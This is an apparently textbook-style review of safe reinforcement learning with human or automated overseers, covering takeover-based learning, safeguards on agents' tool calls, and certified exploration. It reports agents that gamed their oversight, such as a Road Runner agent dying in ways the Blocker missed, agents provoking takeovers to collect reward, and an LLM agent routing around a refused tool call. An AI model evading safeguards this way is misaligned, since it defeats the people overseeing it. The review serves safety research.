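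## Learning from takeovers by a person or another overseer

Most of the safeguards described so far follow a fixed rule, so a trainer can work out in advance which actions they will block. A driving instructor instead takes the wheel when worried, may keep it for several seconds, and in doing so shows the learner how to get out of trouble. Takeover data therefore contain examples of what to do as well as what not to do.

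Data from takeovers comes mostly from situations where the overseer was worried. Unlike a filter, which checks every action, a person may not notice when the agent does something dangerous. The log then looks the same as if the person had approved the action.

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, put both ways an overseer can fail into one bound. Let $\kappa$ be the share of steps on which the agent does something undesired and the person lets it happen, $\epsilon$ the chance that the person's own action is undesired, and $\psi$ the intervention rate. If $C_t$ is 1 when the executed action at step $t$ is undesired and 0 otherwise, then

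$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_t\Big] \le \frac{\kappa + \epsilon\psi}{1-\gamma}$$

A step can go wrong without a takeover, which adds $\kappa$, or during one, which adds $\epsilon\psi$. The denominator adds up the discounted steps. With $\kappa = 0.001$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and a person in control 37 per cent of the time, the bound is 4.7 undesired actions per thousand steps, of which 3.7 are the person's own. If the intervention rate falls to 5 per cent and $\kappa$ stays the same, the bound drops to 1.5, and missed errors make up two-thirds of it. The bound covers only training, not how the agent behaves once the person leaves.

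### A person watching Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) asked in *Trial without Error* whether an agent could learn without a single catastrophe if a person watched every step. One of the researchers watched an agent play a slowed-down Atari game for about four and a half hours and blocked any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. When an action was blocked, the game received a safe action instead and the agent received a penalty in place of the reward, so the agent learned from the action it had proposed.

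The researchers then used the log of states, proposed actions and blocking decisions to train a neural network, called the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours of the agent's training. The researchers set its threshold for blocking low because letting a catastrophic action through was worse than blocking a harmless one.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result |
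|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes, and the agent mastered the game |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes, and good scores |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight |

Agents without oversight had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The researchers chose catastrophes that the overseer could prevent with a single action at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game.

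A comparison agent was penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them after the initial period of human oversight, and it never stopped causing them. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues measured how often the guarded Pong agent still proposed a forbidden move after it had mastered the game, which was about 0.012 times per episode. Making the agent always pick its most probable action didn't help (0.079), but doing so and also freezing its network reduced the rate to zero. During continued learning, the probability the network assigned to the forbidden move fluctuated between one in a billion and 0.3. Once an agent has learned to avoid a mistake, it stops producing examples of it and can then forget to avoid it.

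In Road Runner, the first version of the Blocker failed. The agent could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying an easy level, so it was rewarded for getting past the Blocker. After 16 million frames it found a way of dying that did not resemble the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without a Blocker. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled frames among the 20,000 in the training set. The retrained Blocker cut the death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, so a few labelling errors had made the first version much less effective.

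The labour is the product of three numbers: the seconds a person needs per observation, the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong that was

$$0.8 \times 166 \times 120 \approx 16{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or about four and a half hours. The middle number depends on the agent. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from an agent like that would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which agents might need 100 million frames to reach every dangerous ledge, the estimate is at least a year.

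Blocking also distorted the data the Blocker learned from. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left. After the person blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties. It rarely went under the other two barriers, so the data included few examples from there. Saunders and colleagues estimated that labelling would have taken 70 hours this way, so they started some episodes in the centre or on the right.

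The agents in these experiments are now old, and agents that learn faster may need less supervision overall. But an agent that quickly learns to avoid catastrophes also provides fewer examples of them, as Saunders and colleagues point out, so collecting enough examples can take longer.

### Imitating the overseer

In Atari the person mostly said no. When the person also steers, the simplest way to use the data is to copy the steering. Behavioural cloning trains a policy on pairs of a state and an expert's action $a^*$, usually by minimising

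$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a^*) \sim D}\,[-\log \pi_\theta(a^*|s)]$$

A cloned policy makes small errors that lead it to states the expert never visited, where it makes larger errors. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the episode's length. DAgger, which Ross and co-workers published in 2011, reduces this to linear growth by collecting the expert's actions in states the learner reaches. At each step, a weighted coin toss decides whether the expert's or the learner's action takes effect, and the expert supplies an action either way.

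*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that people who have only intermittent control feel a lag in the steering, overcorrect, and give worse labels. In its human-gated version, the person takes over when the car seems unsafe and keeps full control until handing it back. Only the steps during the takeover are added to the training set $D$, and the loss stays the same.

Suppose a car's agent steers badly at step 10, and the car drifts towards the kerb. The agent begins to steer back at step 12, but the driver, who needs a moment to react, takes over then, brakes, and hands back control after step 20. Human-gated DAgger stores nine pairs, from steps 12 to 20. The agent learns how to brake near a kerb, but its data contain nothing about step 10.

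Kelly and colleagues first trained each method by cloning 10,000 actions, then added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, the human-gated version learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or cloning, with fewer collisions and road departures. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, as the learner took a larger share of control. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the driver's labels had deteriorated by then, though they didn't measure this. The learner was a group of networks, and they used how much the networks' outputs differed when the driver took over to set a threshold for recognising states in which the finished policy was likely to do badly.

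Even a careful overseer gives inconsistent labels. The driver sees things that the agent's sensors don't detect, and *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) points out that people also act on memory, so they may respond differently to the same state. If a driver passes a parked car on the left half the time and on the right otherwise, a policy trained to minimise squared error learns the average of the two steering actions and drives into the car. A policy that outputs a probability for each action can represent both choices.

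### Ranking the overseer's action above the agent's

Imitation discards the steps the agent took on its own. An off-policy learner can keep those steps, but if it trains only on executed actions, it learns nothing about the action the overseer refused. Three related methods address this by adding a term to the critic's loss that compares the refused action with the overseer's.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, used a trained driving policy $\mathcal{E}$ as the overseer. It takes over whenever it would give the agent's action too low a probability. The method, EGPO, trains the critic with

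$$L = \beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{B}^{\mathcal{E}},\, a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{B}^{\mathcal{E}},\, a \sim \mathcal{E}}[Q(s,a)]\big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{B}}\,[(y - Q(s,a))^2]$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ contains all steps, $\mathcal{B}^{\mathcal{E}}$ only those during takeovers, and $y$ is the usual target of reward plus discounted next value. In takeover states, the part in round brackets lowers the value of whatever the agent would now choose and raises the value of what the expert did.

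Without a limit on takeovers, the agent can collect a high reward by provoking them and letting the expert drive. EGPO therefore limits the expected number of takeover steps per episode, using a penalty whose weight rises whenever the agent exceeds the limit. When Peng, Li and colleagues removed the limit, the agent learned to head straight for the edge of the road, and it completed no routes in tests without the expert.

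After about 200,000 training steps, the agent using the full method completed 85 per cent of routes on unfamiliar test maps, compared with 86 per cent for the expert. The agent's completion rate fell to 80 per cent without the comparison in the loss and to 79 per cent without the task reward. These drops are small compared with the variation across five runs. With weaker experts, which completed 60 or 30 per cent of routes, the agent crashed more often in training and earned less reward in tests.

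Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, put a person in the expert's place and dropped the task reward. Their method, HACO, stores the proposed action $a$, the executed action $\tilde a$ (the person's, during a takeover) and a flag $I$ that is 1 during takeovers. The critic's loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big[(y - Q(s,\tilde a))^2 + I\,(Q(s,a) - Q(s,\tilde a))\big]$$

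where $y$ now contains only the discounted next value and a bonus for varied actions. A second critic predicts the future cost of takeovers, and the policy maximises the first critic's estimate minus the second's.

HACO applies a cost only on the first step of a takeover. The cost is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the agent's action and the person's. HACO uses the cosine because people react late. In the kerb example, a fixed cost would fully penalise the agent's correct move at step 12. With the cosine, the cost is small if that move resembled the driver's. But the cosine ignores the size of the actions, so the cost is zero if the agent brakes gently when the driver brakes hard.

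After 30,000 training steps, or about 50 minutes, the agents completed 83 per cent of test routes. The person was in control for about 8,300 of those steps, and the agents crashed about 30 times during training. SAC without an overseer reached 82 per cent after a million steps and about 2,770 crashes. With a fixed cost in place of the cosine, the agent learned to stay where it started. When the person took over less often but for longer, the success rate fell to 40 per cent. Each of these last two results comes from a single run.

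Proxy value propagation (PVP), by Peng, Mo and colleagues, replaces the comparison with fixed targets:

$$I\,\big[(Q(s,\tilde a) - 1)^2 + (Q(s,a) + 1)^2\big]$$

Multiplying out PVP's loss gives $2\,(Q(s,a) - Q(s,\tilde a))$, which is twice HACO's comparison, plus the squares of both values and a constant. The squares keep the values near 1 and −1, whereas the comparison alone would keep improving as the gap between them widened. The ordinary target, again without a reward, then spreads these values to steps on which nobody intervened. PVP also stores the person's steps and the agent's in separate buffers and draws equally from both, so that corrections are still sampled often when they are rare.

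Takeovers can't simply be converted into a reward of +1 for the person's actions and −1 for the refused ones. A reward belongs to a transition, and nobody knows which state a refused action would have led to, so only the +1 can enter the data. The agent can then earn it by misbehaving until the person takes over. In a preliminary experiment, Peng, Mo and colleagues found that an agent trained this way learned nothing useful.

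PVP has a related weakness because its loss lowers the value of the action the driver overrode, but not of the earlier action that caused the trouble. In the kerb example, the driver's braking at step 12 has a value of 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the action at step 11 that led there gets 0.99, and the bad steering move at step 10 gets 0.98. This may matter less in practice because people also demonstrated ordinary driving. The five participants, all students, were told to step in whenever they would have acted differently, and were advised to drive the first episode or two themselves.

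The table compares the methods in the same driving simulator, where the human driver used a keyboard. The last column gives the share of test routes that the agent completed alone.

| Method | Steps under human control | Crashes in training | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-gated DAgger | 39,000 of 51,000 | 56 | 5% |
| Imitation with extra weight on takeovers | 35,800 of 45,000 | 52 | 47% |
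| HACO | 19,200 of 40,000 | 130 | 14% |
| PVP | 14,600 of 40,000 | 77 | 86% |
| TD3, no overseer | 0 of 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 70% |

HACO's 14 per cent is hard to reconcile with the 83 per cent in its own paper, especially as the two papers share three authors. Drivers in the earlier study used a steering wheel, and the 83 per cent is an average of three runs, while the 14 per cent appears to come from a single run. The gap shows how much a result can depend on the person and the controls. Peng, Mo and colleagues also report each method's best saved policy, which makes every method look better than it is.

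Part of PVP's advantage came from making the agent easier to supervise. Its policy has no random component, because drivers found a jittery car tiring and hard to correct in time. In a second simulator, a version with a random policy completed 20 per cent of routes, while the standard version completed 73 per cent.

### Treating the takeover as a penalty

All of these methods assume that the overseer acts well. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) assumes only that the overseer tends to step in when the agent does badly. For example, a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision isn't demonstrating good driving, but the braking still suggests that the agent had been driving badly.

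RLIF gives a reward of −1 to the last transition before a takeover and 0 to every other transition, including those under the person's control. It stores every transition with the executed action and trains an ordinary off-policy learner, here a variant of SAC. In the kerb example, the penalty falls on step 11. If the car is by then drifting so badly that a takeover follows whatever the agent does, every action at step 11 comes to have a value of −1, and the bad move at step 10 gets −0.99. Driving straight at step 10 keeps a value near 0, so the agent learns to avoid the bad move at the step where it still had a choice. The agent's correct move at step 12 is not penalised, because it was never executed.

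Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated overseers. They used one network to generate the overseer's actions and a separate value function to judge whether the agent's action was worse than the overseer's. If it was, the overseer stepped in with probability 0.95, and otherwise with probability 0.05. The table gives results for a simulated two-legged walker, on a scale where 100 is a reference expert's score.

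| | Overseer scores 110 | Overseer scores 20 |
|---|---|---|
| RLIF, good judgement of when to step in | 109 | 103 |
| RLIF, poor judgement | 79 | 34 |
| RLIF, random timing | 107 | 19 |
| Human-gated DAgger | 54 | 12 |
| Human-gated DAgger, random timing | 113 | 20 |

An overseer who walks badly can still train an agent to walk well by judging well when to take over. When takeovers came at random times, RLIF's agents ended up about as good as the overseer. One likely reason is that the overseer's own steps never receive the penalty for triggering a takeover, so the critic assigns them higher values even when takeovers are random.

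The comparison with imitation isn't quite even. In the fourth row, the overseer stepped in when its action differed enough from the agent's, while RLIF's overseer used a value function that contained considerable knowledge of the task. When a strong overseer intervened at random times and controlled 85 per cent of steps, imitation did slightly better than RLIF. All the runs began with a few expert demonstrations.

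Luo and colleagues then had a person supervise a real robot arm with two cameras. Starting from five imperfect demonstrations, the arm learned in about 20 minutes to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It succeeded in all 20 test trials, but with so few trials the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The arm also unfolded a cloth in 95 per cent of trials.

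Work on physical machines has continued, including on mobile robots in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025). *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes HIL-SERL, an existing system that stores the person's corrections both with the demonstrations and with the agent's ordinary experience. In such systems the operator generally still has to watch, decide when to step in and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* gives these jobs to a second agent that learns alongside the first, and keeps the person as a backup. The second agent is a safeguard that changes throughout training, so any stored record whose meaning depends on its behaviour goes out of date.

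### When the overseer is wrong

The methods respond differently to a mistaken overseer because they store different things.

| Method | Before the takeover | During the takeover | After the takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-gated DAgger | Nothing | The person's actions | Nothing |
| EGPO | The agent's actions and the task reward | The expert's actions, the task reward and a takeover flag | The agent's actions and the task reward |
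| HACO | The agent's actions | Both actions, with a cost on the first step | The agent's actions |
| PVP | The agent's actions | Both actions, with values of 1 and −1 | The agent's actions |
| RLIF | The agent's actions, with −1 on the last step | The person's actions, with reward 0 | The agent's actions, with reward 0 |

An overseer's random mistakes do limited damage. Under RLIF, if an overseer intervenes on 95 per cent of bad actions and 5 per cent of good ones, the actions' average rewards are −0.95 and −0.05. At 60 and 40 per cent, the averages are −0.6 and −0.4, so bad actions still score lower, but the agent needs many more examples to detect the difference. Consistent blind spots are worse because further training reinforces them. If a driver never takes over when the car follows too closely, tailgating earns a reward of 0, the highest RLIF gives. PVP likewise treats steps without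 a takeover as acceptable. Human-gated DAgger doesn't record those steps as approved, but it also gives the agent no reason to stop tailgating.

Poor corrections harm the methods that copy them. PVP gives the person's action a value of 1 whatever its quality, which Peng, Mo and colleagues list as one of the method's limitations. A competent overseer's habits also affect what the agent learns. Li, Peng and Zhou noticed that people usually rescued the car by slowing it down, and that the trained agents drove slowly and gave way too often.

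The choice of method therefore depends on what the overseer can do. A skilled driver with good controls can provide actions worth ranking or copying. RLIF is better suited to someone who recognises trouble but handles the robot clumsily. In either case, the trainer can't estimate $\kappa$, the rate of missed errors, from the takeover log, but can do so by asking a second person to review a random sample of the stretches in which nobody intervened.

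### Blocked tool calls

An agent built on a language model acts by writing text, including tool calls such as a command to delete a directory. During reinforcement learning, a filter or a person can refuse a call or run a different one instead. None of the experiments above trained this kind of agent, so the claims below are deductions from the rules for stored actions and still need testing.

If the filter refuses the call and returns an error message, the message becomes part of the next state. The trainer can store the call as the model wrote it, followed by the refusal, and this record is accurate as long as the filter stays in place. The model can also read the message and look for another way to get the same result, so the filter has to cover the alternatives too.

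If the filter silently replaces the agent's call with a different one, the trainer has to keep the two texts separate. Training PPO on the substitute would bring back the bias that comes from training on executed actions instead of the ones the agent chose. If a person rewrote the call, the new text can be used as a demonstration with its own imitation loss, as in human-gated DAgger.

If training discards every episode that contains a blocked call, a constant added to every reward can determine whether the blocked call becomes more or less probable, as with importance weighting in the earlier three-action example. Subtracting the average reward of the remaining episodes removes this dependence, but it can also leave the blocked call's score unchanged, in which case the model never learns to stop proposing it.

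Many training set-ups give one score to a whole episode. If the model makes forty calls and the filter blocks one, lowering the episode's score as a penalty makes all forty less probable, including the thirty-nine that were fine. Penalizing only the blocked call avoids this, if the training code can assign rewards to single steps.

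## Widening the permitted region during training

Trainers usually begin with a cautious safeguard because nobody yet knows exactly which situations are dangerous. If the safeguard stays that cautious, it limits how good the agent can become.

Suppose a robot works in a corridor of numbered cells, and its safeguard keeps it in cells 0 to 4. A job in cell 3 gives a reward of 5, and one in cell 6 gives 20. Cell 6 is safe, but the safeguard's model of the corridor isn't enough to establish that. The robot will never do better than the job in cell 3, however long it trains. To get the robot to cell 6, the trainer has to enlarge the permitted region without trying anything that might turn out to be unsafe.

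### Certifying new states from old ones

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) describes a procedure for widening the permitted region. The agent knows where each action leads, but not which states are safe. A state is safe if its safety score is at least $h$, and the agent can measure the score only in the state it is visiting.

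If the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a measurement in one state limits how low the score can be nearby. The procedure certifies a state $s$ if some state $s'$ in the known safe region satisfies

$$l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h$$

Here $l(s')$ is the lowest plausible score at $s'$, given the measurements so far, and $d(s,s')$ is the distance between the two states.

Suppose the score in cell 0 of the corridor is 1.0, the required minimum is 0.2, and the score changes by at most 0.2 per cell. Cell 4 then has a score of at least $1.0 - 4 \times 0.2 = 0.2$, so the robot may enter cells 1 to 4. Cell 5's score could be as low as 0, so that cell stays off limits. The robot goes to cell 4 and measures 0.6, well above the worst case. Since $0.6 - 2 \times 0.2 = 0.2$, this reading certifies cells 5 and 6, and the robot can now take the better job without having entered an uncertified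 cell.

Measurement errors slow this down. If a reading can be off by 0.1, the robot can count on only 0.5 in cell 4, which is enough to certify cell 5 but not cell 6. It then has to measure again in cell 5.

The robot also needs an incentive to visit cell 4, because if it followed only the reward, it would go to cell 3 and stay there. Turchetta and colleagues' agent looks for "expanders", certified states where a favourable reading would certify at least one new state, and visits the one whose score is most uncertain. It estimates the scores with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values at unmeasured points, with a margin of error for each.

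Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the agent never enters a state whose score is below the minimum. They also prove that after a finite number of measurements the agent has certified every state it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. The more sharply the score can vary, the more measurements this takes.

The proof depends on the limit $L$ being correct. If the score in the corridor can actually fall by 0.3 per cell, cell 3 may have a score of 0.1, and the robot would enter it with a certificate that only looks valid. Measurements inside the safe region can't rule this out, because the score may change more steeply just outside it.

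The guarantee also covers only what the robot can reach. Suppose it measures 0.4 in cell 5 and 0.2 in cell 6, and the second reading isn't enough to certify any more cells. Cell 7 might be a wet patch with a score of 0, with safe floor beyond it and the best job in the building in cell 12. The robot will never reach cell 12, and no procedure could get it there without crossing cell 7. A camera might certify cell 12 from a distance, but the robot would still need another route.

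### The way back

A state can be safe to occupy and still trap the agent. For example, a rover that drives onto the flat floor of a crater may be unable to climb out. Turchetta and colleagues therefore let the agent visit a new state only if it can travel there from the known safe region and back to that region through states with certified scores.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, had made the ability to return their definition of safety. They observed that most exploration algorithms assume an agent can get from any state to any other, so that it can eventually undo every mistake. A helicopter that has crashed can't. They call an exploring policy $\delta$-safe if an operator could recall the agent at a random time $T$ and it would get home with probability at least $\delta$:

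$$\max_{\pi_r}\ \Pr(\text{the agent reaches } s_0 \text{ from } s_T \text{ by following } \pi_r) \ge \delta$$

The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about its environment, and a single return policy $\pi_r$ has to work across that uncertainty. Suppose a building has two exits, but one leads into a room with no way out, and the agent doesn't know which. A way home certainly exists, but the agent has only an even chance of picking it.

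Moldovan and Abbeel also show that a list of safe states and actions can't define safety, because the same action can belong to both a safe policy and an unsafe one. If an action has a 1 per cent chance of stranding the agent and $\delta$ is 0.98, the agent can take it twice and still have a 98.01 per cent chance of getting home, but a third time would bring that chance below $\delta$. A shield that checks each state and action separately can't enforce this limit unless the state includes a count of how many times the agent has taken the action.

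Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore enforce a stricter condition that is quick to compute. In one of their small grids, the stricter condition doubled the estimated chance of failure, so the agent was more careful than necessary.

They tested the method with a simulated rover on height data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but up slopes of no more than 5 degrees. The table shows how much each version of the method reduced uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps.

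| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

Without a return condition, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the strictest condition in the table more than doubled how much it learned. Relaxing the condition from 98 to 70 per cent raised that amount almost fivefold. At 100 per cent, safe exploration was no longer possible.

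Turchetta and colleagues used a 120 m by 70 m area of Mars with much finer cells, and removed one part of their procedure at a time. Without the return condition, the rover quickly reached a place with no safe way onward. Without the safety check, it tried a slope that was too steep, as did a rover that moved at random. Without the search for expanders, it stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area. The full procedure explored more than 80 per cent of the safely reachable area within 525 iterations. But because the researchers had to tune the terrain model to get both safety and good exploration, and used narrower margins of error than their theorem requires, the test supports the design of the procedure more than the theorem's guarantee.

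### Safe policies instead of safe states

The corridor procedure needs to know where every action leads, which nobody knows exactly for a walking robot. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, apply the same idea to a system whose dynamics the agent has to learn, and they certify whole policies instead of states. The agent keeps a set $\mathcal{F}$ of all the models of the dynamics that fit its data. It may run a policy $\pi$ if the expected total cost of an episode, $J_c$, stays within a budget $d$ even under the worst of these models:

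$$\max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} J_c(\pi, f) \le d$$

Suppose the budget is 1. Depending on how slippery the floor is, the expected cost is between 0.1 and 0.4 for driving slowly and between 0.2 and 1.3 for driving fast. Because driving fast could exceed the budget, the robot may only drive slowly at first. Doing so gives it data about the floor, which might narrow the range for driving fast to between 0.3 and 0.8. The robot may then drive fast, although it has never tried it.

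ActSafe works in two stages. For a fixed number of episodes, the agent ignores the task reward and picks the permitted policy that visits the states and actions its model is least certain about. Then it pursues the reward. In the practical version, it does this by planning with the most favourable plausible model for reward and the least favourable one for cost.

The theory assumes smooth dynamics, reliable margins of error and at least one policy that is safe from the start. Under these conditions, As and colleagues prove that every episode stays within the budget with high probability, and that the final policy is close to the best one in the reachable set. Their bound on the number of episodes contains the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64. The bound guarantees that learning ends but isn't useful for predicting when.

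In tests on a pendulum and a cart with a pole, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without incurring any safety cost. A version that ignored the model's uncertainty did incur costs, as did an existing method that explores without regard to safety. Because ActSafe explored more cautiously, its final reward was lower than that of either alternative.

In larger tasks, a simulated robot navigated by camera. A neural network with random weights can't be used to certify that actions are safe, so every agent first collected 200,000 steps of data with no safety requirement. After that, ActSafe broke the constraint much less than the other methods and earned slightly less reward than the best of them. The initial period made up less than 5 per cent of the total, and its data could be collected under supervision, which is how As and colleagues justify it. For a trainer without a simulator or a laboratory,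 however, accidents are most likely during those steps.

### A backup policy that keeps to a budget

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, criticize ActSafe because its first stage teaches the agent a policy unrelated to its task, and the agent may earn very little reward until that stage ends. Their method, SOOPER, combines ActSafe's two stages. It starts with a safe but mediocre backup policy, which the trainer obtains from a simulator or recorded data.

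At each step, the safeguard adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the agent took its proposed action and the backup policy then took over. If the total is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy acts. For example, if the budget is 10, the cost so far is 4 and the predicted further cost is 5.5, the agent may proceed. If the cost so far then rises to 4.5 and the next proposed action has a predicted cost of 6, the backup policy takes over. It can still finish the episode within the budget, because the previous total of 9.5 already included a pessimistic estimate of the backup policy's cost from this point.

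The pessimistic estimate is an ordinary learned cost critic with a penalty added at every step for the model's uncertainty. As the model improves, the penalty shrinks, so the safeguard permits more actions without a separate procedure for widening the permitted region.

The agent trains mostly inside its learned model. A simulated episode ends wherever the backup policy would take over, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the backup policy would go on to earn. If that estimate is 6, the agent learns to take a permitted route worth more than 6 if it can find one, and otherwise learns to hand over. Intervention penalizes the agent only through the reward it loses, so the trainer has no separate penalty to tune. On top of the task reward, the agent receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states and actions, which gives it a reason to explore where it expects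 little task reward.

Wendl and colleagues prove that every episode meets the cost constraint with high probability. They also limit the total reward lost during $N$ episodes, compared with running the best safe policy from the start, to the order of

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$$

where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. If $\Gamma$ stayed constant, a hundred times as many episodes would mean only ten times the total loss. But $\Gamma$ also grows with $N$, and the loss per episode is certain to vanish only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$, which requires very regular dynamics.

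The assumption about the backup policy is also strong. From every state, its expected future cost must be no higher than the best safe policy's. It therefore has to handle states it would never enter by itself, and the learner is likely to hand over control in such states. As with ActSafe, the constraint applies to the expected cost of an episode, so it doesn't forbid any particular state. The proof also requires the best policy to stay strictly below the budget, so the budget can't be zero.

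SOOPER stayed within its budget throughout training on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the backup policy had trained on. It did at least as well as any competing method that also met the constraint. Wendl and colleagues then trained a real remote-controlled car to drive past three tyres to a goal. Over five runs, the car met the constraint throughout training and finished with about twice the backup policy's reward. This is better evidence than most work on safe exploration offers, because the learning took place on the car itself. However, the main comparisons leave out ActSafe, so they don't show how much combining the two stages helped. Krause is a co-author of all three expansion methods described here, so independent tests would strengthen the evidence.

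### Recovery policies and guides

Some trainers have neither a certified starting region nor a backup policy, but do have records of things going wrong. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, learn the safeguard from such records. Their agent has a task policy, which pursues only the reward, and a recovery policy, which tries only to reduce danger. A risk critic estimates the discounted probability of a violation,

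$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,k}\, c_{t+k}\Big]$$

where $c$ is 1 in a forbidden state, which ends the episode, and 0 elsewhere. If the estimate for the proposed action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

The discount factor determines how early a takeover happens. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.8$ and a threshold of 0.3, a certain collision five steps ahead has a value of 0.33 and triggers a takeover, while one six steps ahead has a value of 0.26 and doesn't.

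The critic and the recovery policy first train on deliberate violations, collected, for example, by steering the agent towards the nearest obstacle under supervision. Both then keep learning from the agent's own experience. When a robot arm had to lift one block without toppling the others, performance fell sharply without the initial training, but much less when only the later updates were missing. The researchers supplied 20,000 recorded transitions, but 1,000 were enough for good results.

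Thananjeyan and colleagues store the proposed action for the task policy and the executed action for the risk critic. When they stored the executed action for both, the task policy rarely succeeded. Krasowski and colleagues had found that the kind of record made almost no difference with SAC. Thananjeyan and colleagues also used SAC, so that finding doesn't hold for every safeguard.

Across six simulated tasks, Recovery RL had 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method, and about 3 times as many on a real surgical research robot. Because the researchers add 1 to both counts, the ratio can favour cautious agents that rarely succeed. For example, an agent with 10 successes and no violations scores 11, while one with 900 successes and 99 violations scores about 9. But in the block-lifting task, the version of Recovery RL that used a learned model to plan recoveries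 had both the most successes and the fewest violations.

The method has no formal guarantee. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy had failed to avoid it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that detection by the critic could trigger a request for human help instead.

A trainer with a simulator or a laboratory can train the safeguard there. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, train a "guide" in a controlled environment that signals violations but has no task reward. Because the guide learns to explore safely without a particular goal, it can help with a task nobody specified beforehand. Once the real task begins, the guide helps choose actions, and a new policy, called the student, imitates it at first. As the student becomes more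 reliable, Yang and colleagues gradually remove the guide's influence.

Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, add a laboratory stage between simulation and real-world deployment. They train a task policy and a backup policy, and block unsafe actions while the agent explores in the laboratory. Before deployment, they calculate lower bounds on expected performance and safety in new environments. They also test the method on a four-legged robot in real indoor spaces.

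How well a guide works depends on how closely the two environments match. Zubia and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that earlier work made the transfer safe only if the dynamics that matter for safety stayed the same. A guide that learned to brake on dry floors, for example, may brake too late on wet ones. Before the transfer, their method trains the agent to withstand changes in the dynamics, and they prove under mild assumptions that the agent then stays safe.

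### Mistaken blocks persist

Training is more likely to correct a learning safeguard for permitting a dangerous action than for blocking a safe one. The agent may try the dangerous action and have an accident, which reveals the mistake. But nobody tries a blocked action, so training produces no evidence that it was safe.

Suppose a learned filter classifies 500 dangerous actions and 500 safe ones, and mistakenly permits 50 of the dangerous actions and blocks 50 of the safe ones. The agent tries everything the filter permits. After each accident, the filter blocks the action that caused it and one safe action that resembles it.

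| | Dangerous actions permitted | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 |
| After training, blocking only what caused an accident | 0 | 50 |
| After training, also blocking one similar action each time | 0 | 100 |

Accidents stop in both cases, so a trainer who watches only the accident record will think the filter has become perfect, even though in the last row the filter makes as many mistakes in total as before.

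An agent can also take a dangerous action many times before it causes an accident. If the action has a one in a thousand chance of causing an accident each time, there is a 37 per cent chance that the agent will take it a thousand times without one.

The table of fatal actions that Shperberg and colleagues used in the lava grid is learned from experience, yet it should never block a safe action, because it blocks only actions that have already proved fatal. This suggests that persistent mistaken blocks arise when a safeguard generalises to untried actions, not from learning itself.

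Shperberg and colleagues discuss alternatives to a table for tasks with too many combinations to store. A Bloom filter, a compact way to record which items belong to a set, always blocks a recorded catastrophe but sometimes blocks a safe action by chance. A trained classifier can recognise dangers the agent hasn't met, but it may also block safe actions or let the agent repeat an old mistake. They suggest combining a table with a classifier, but their experiments test only the table.

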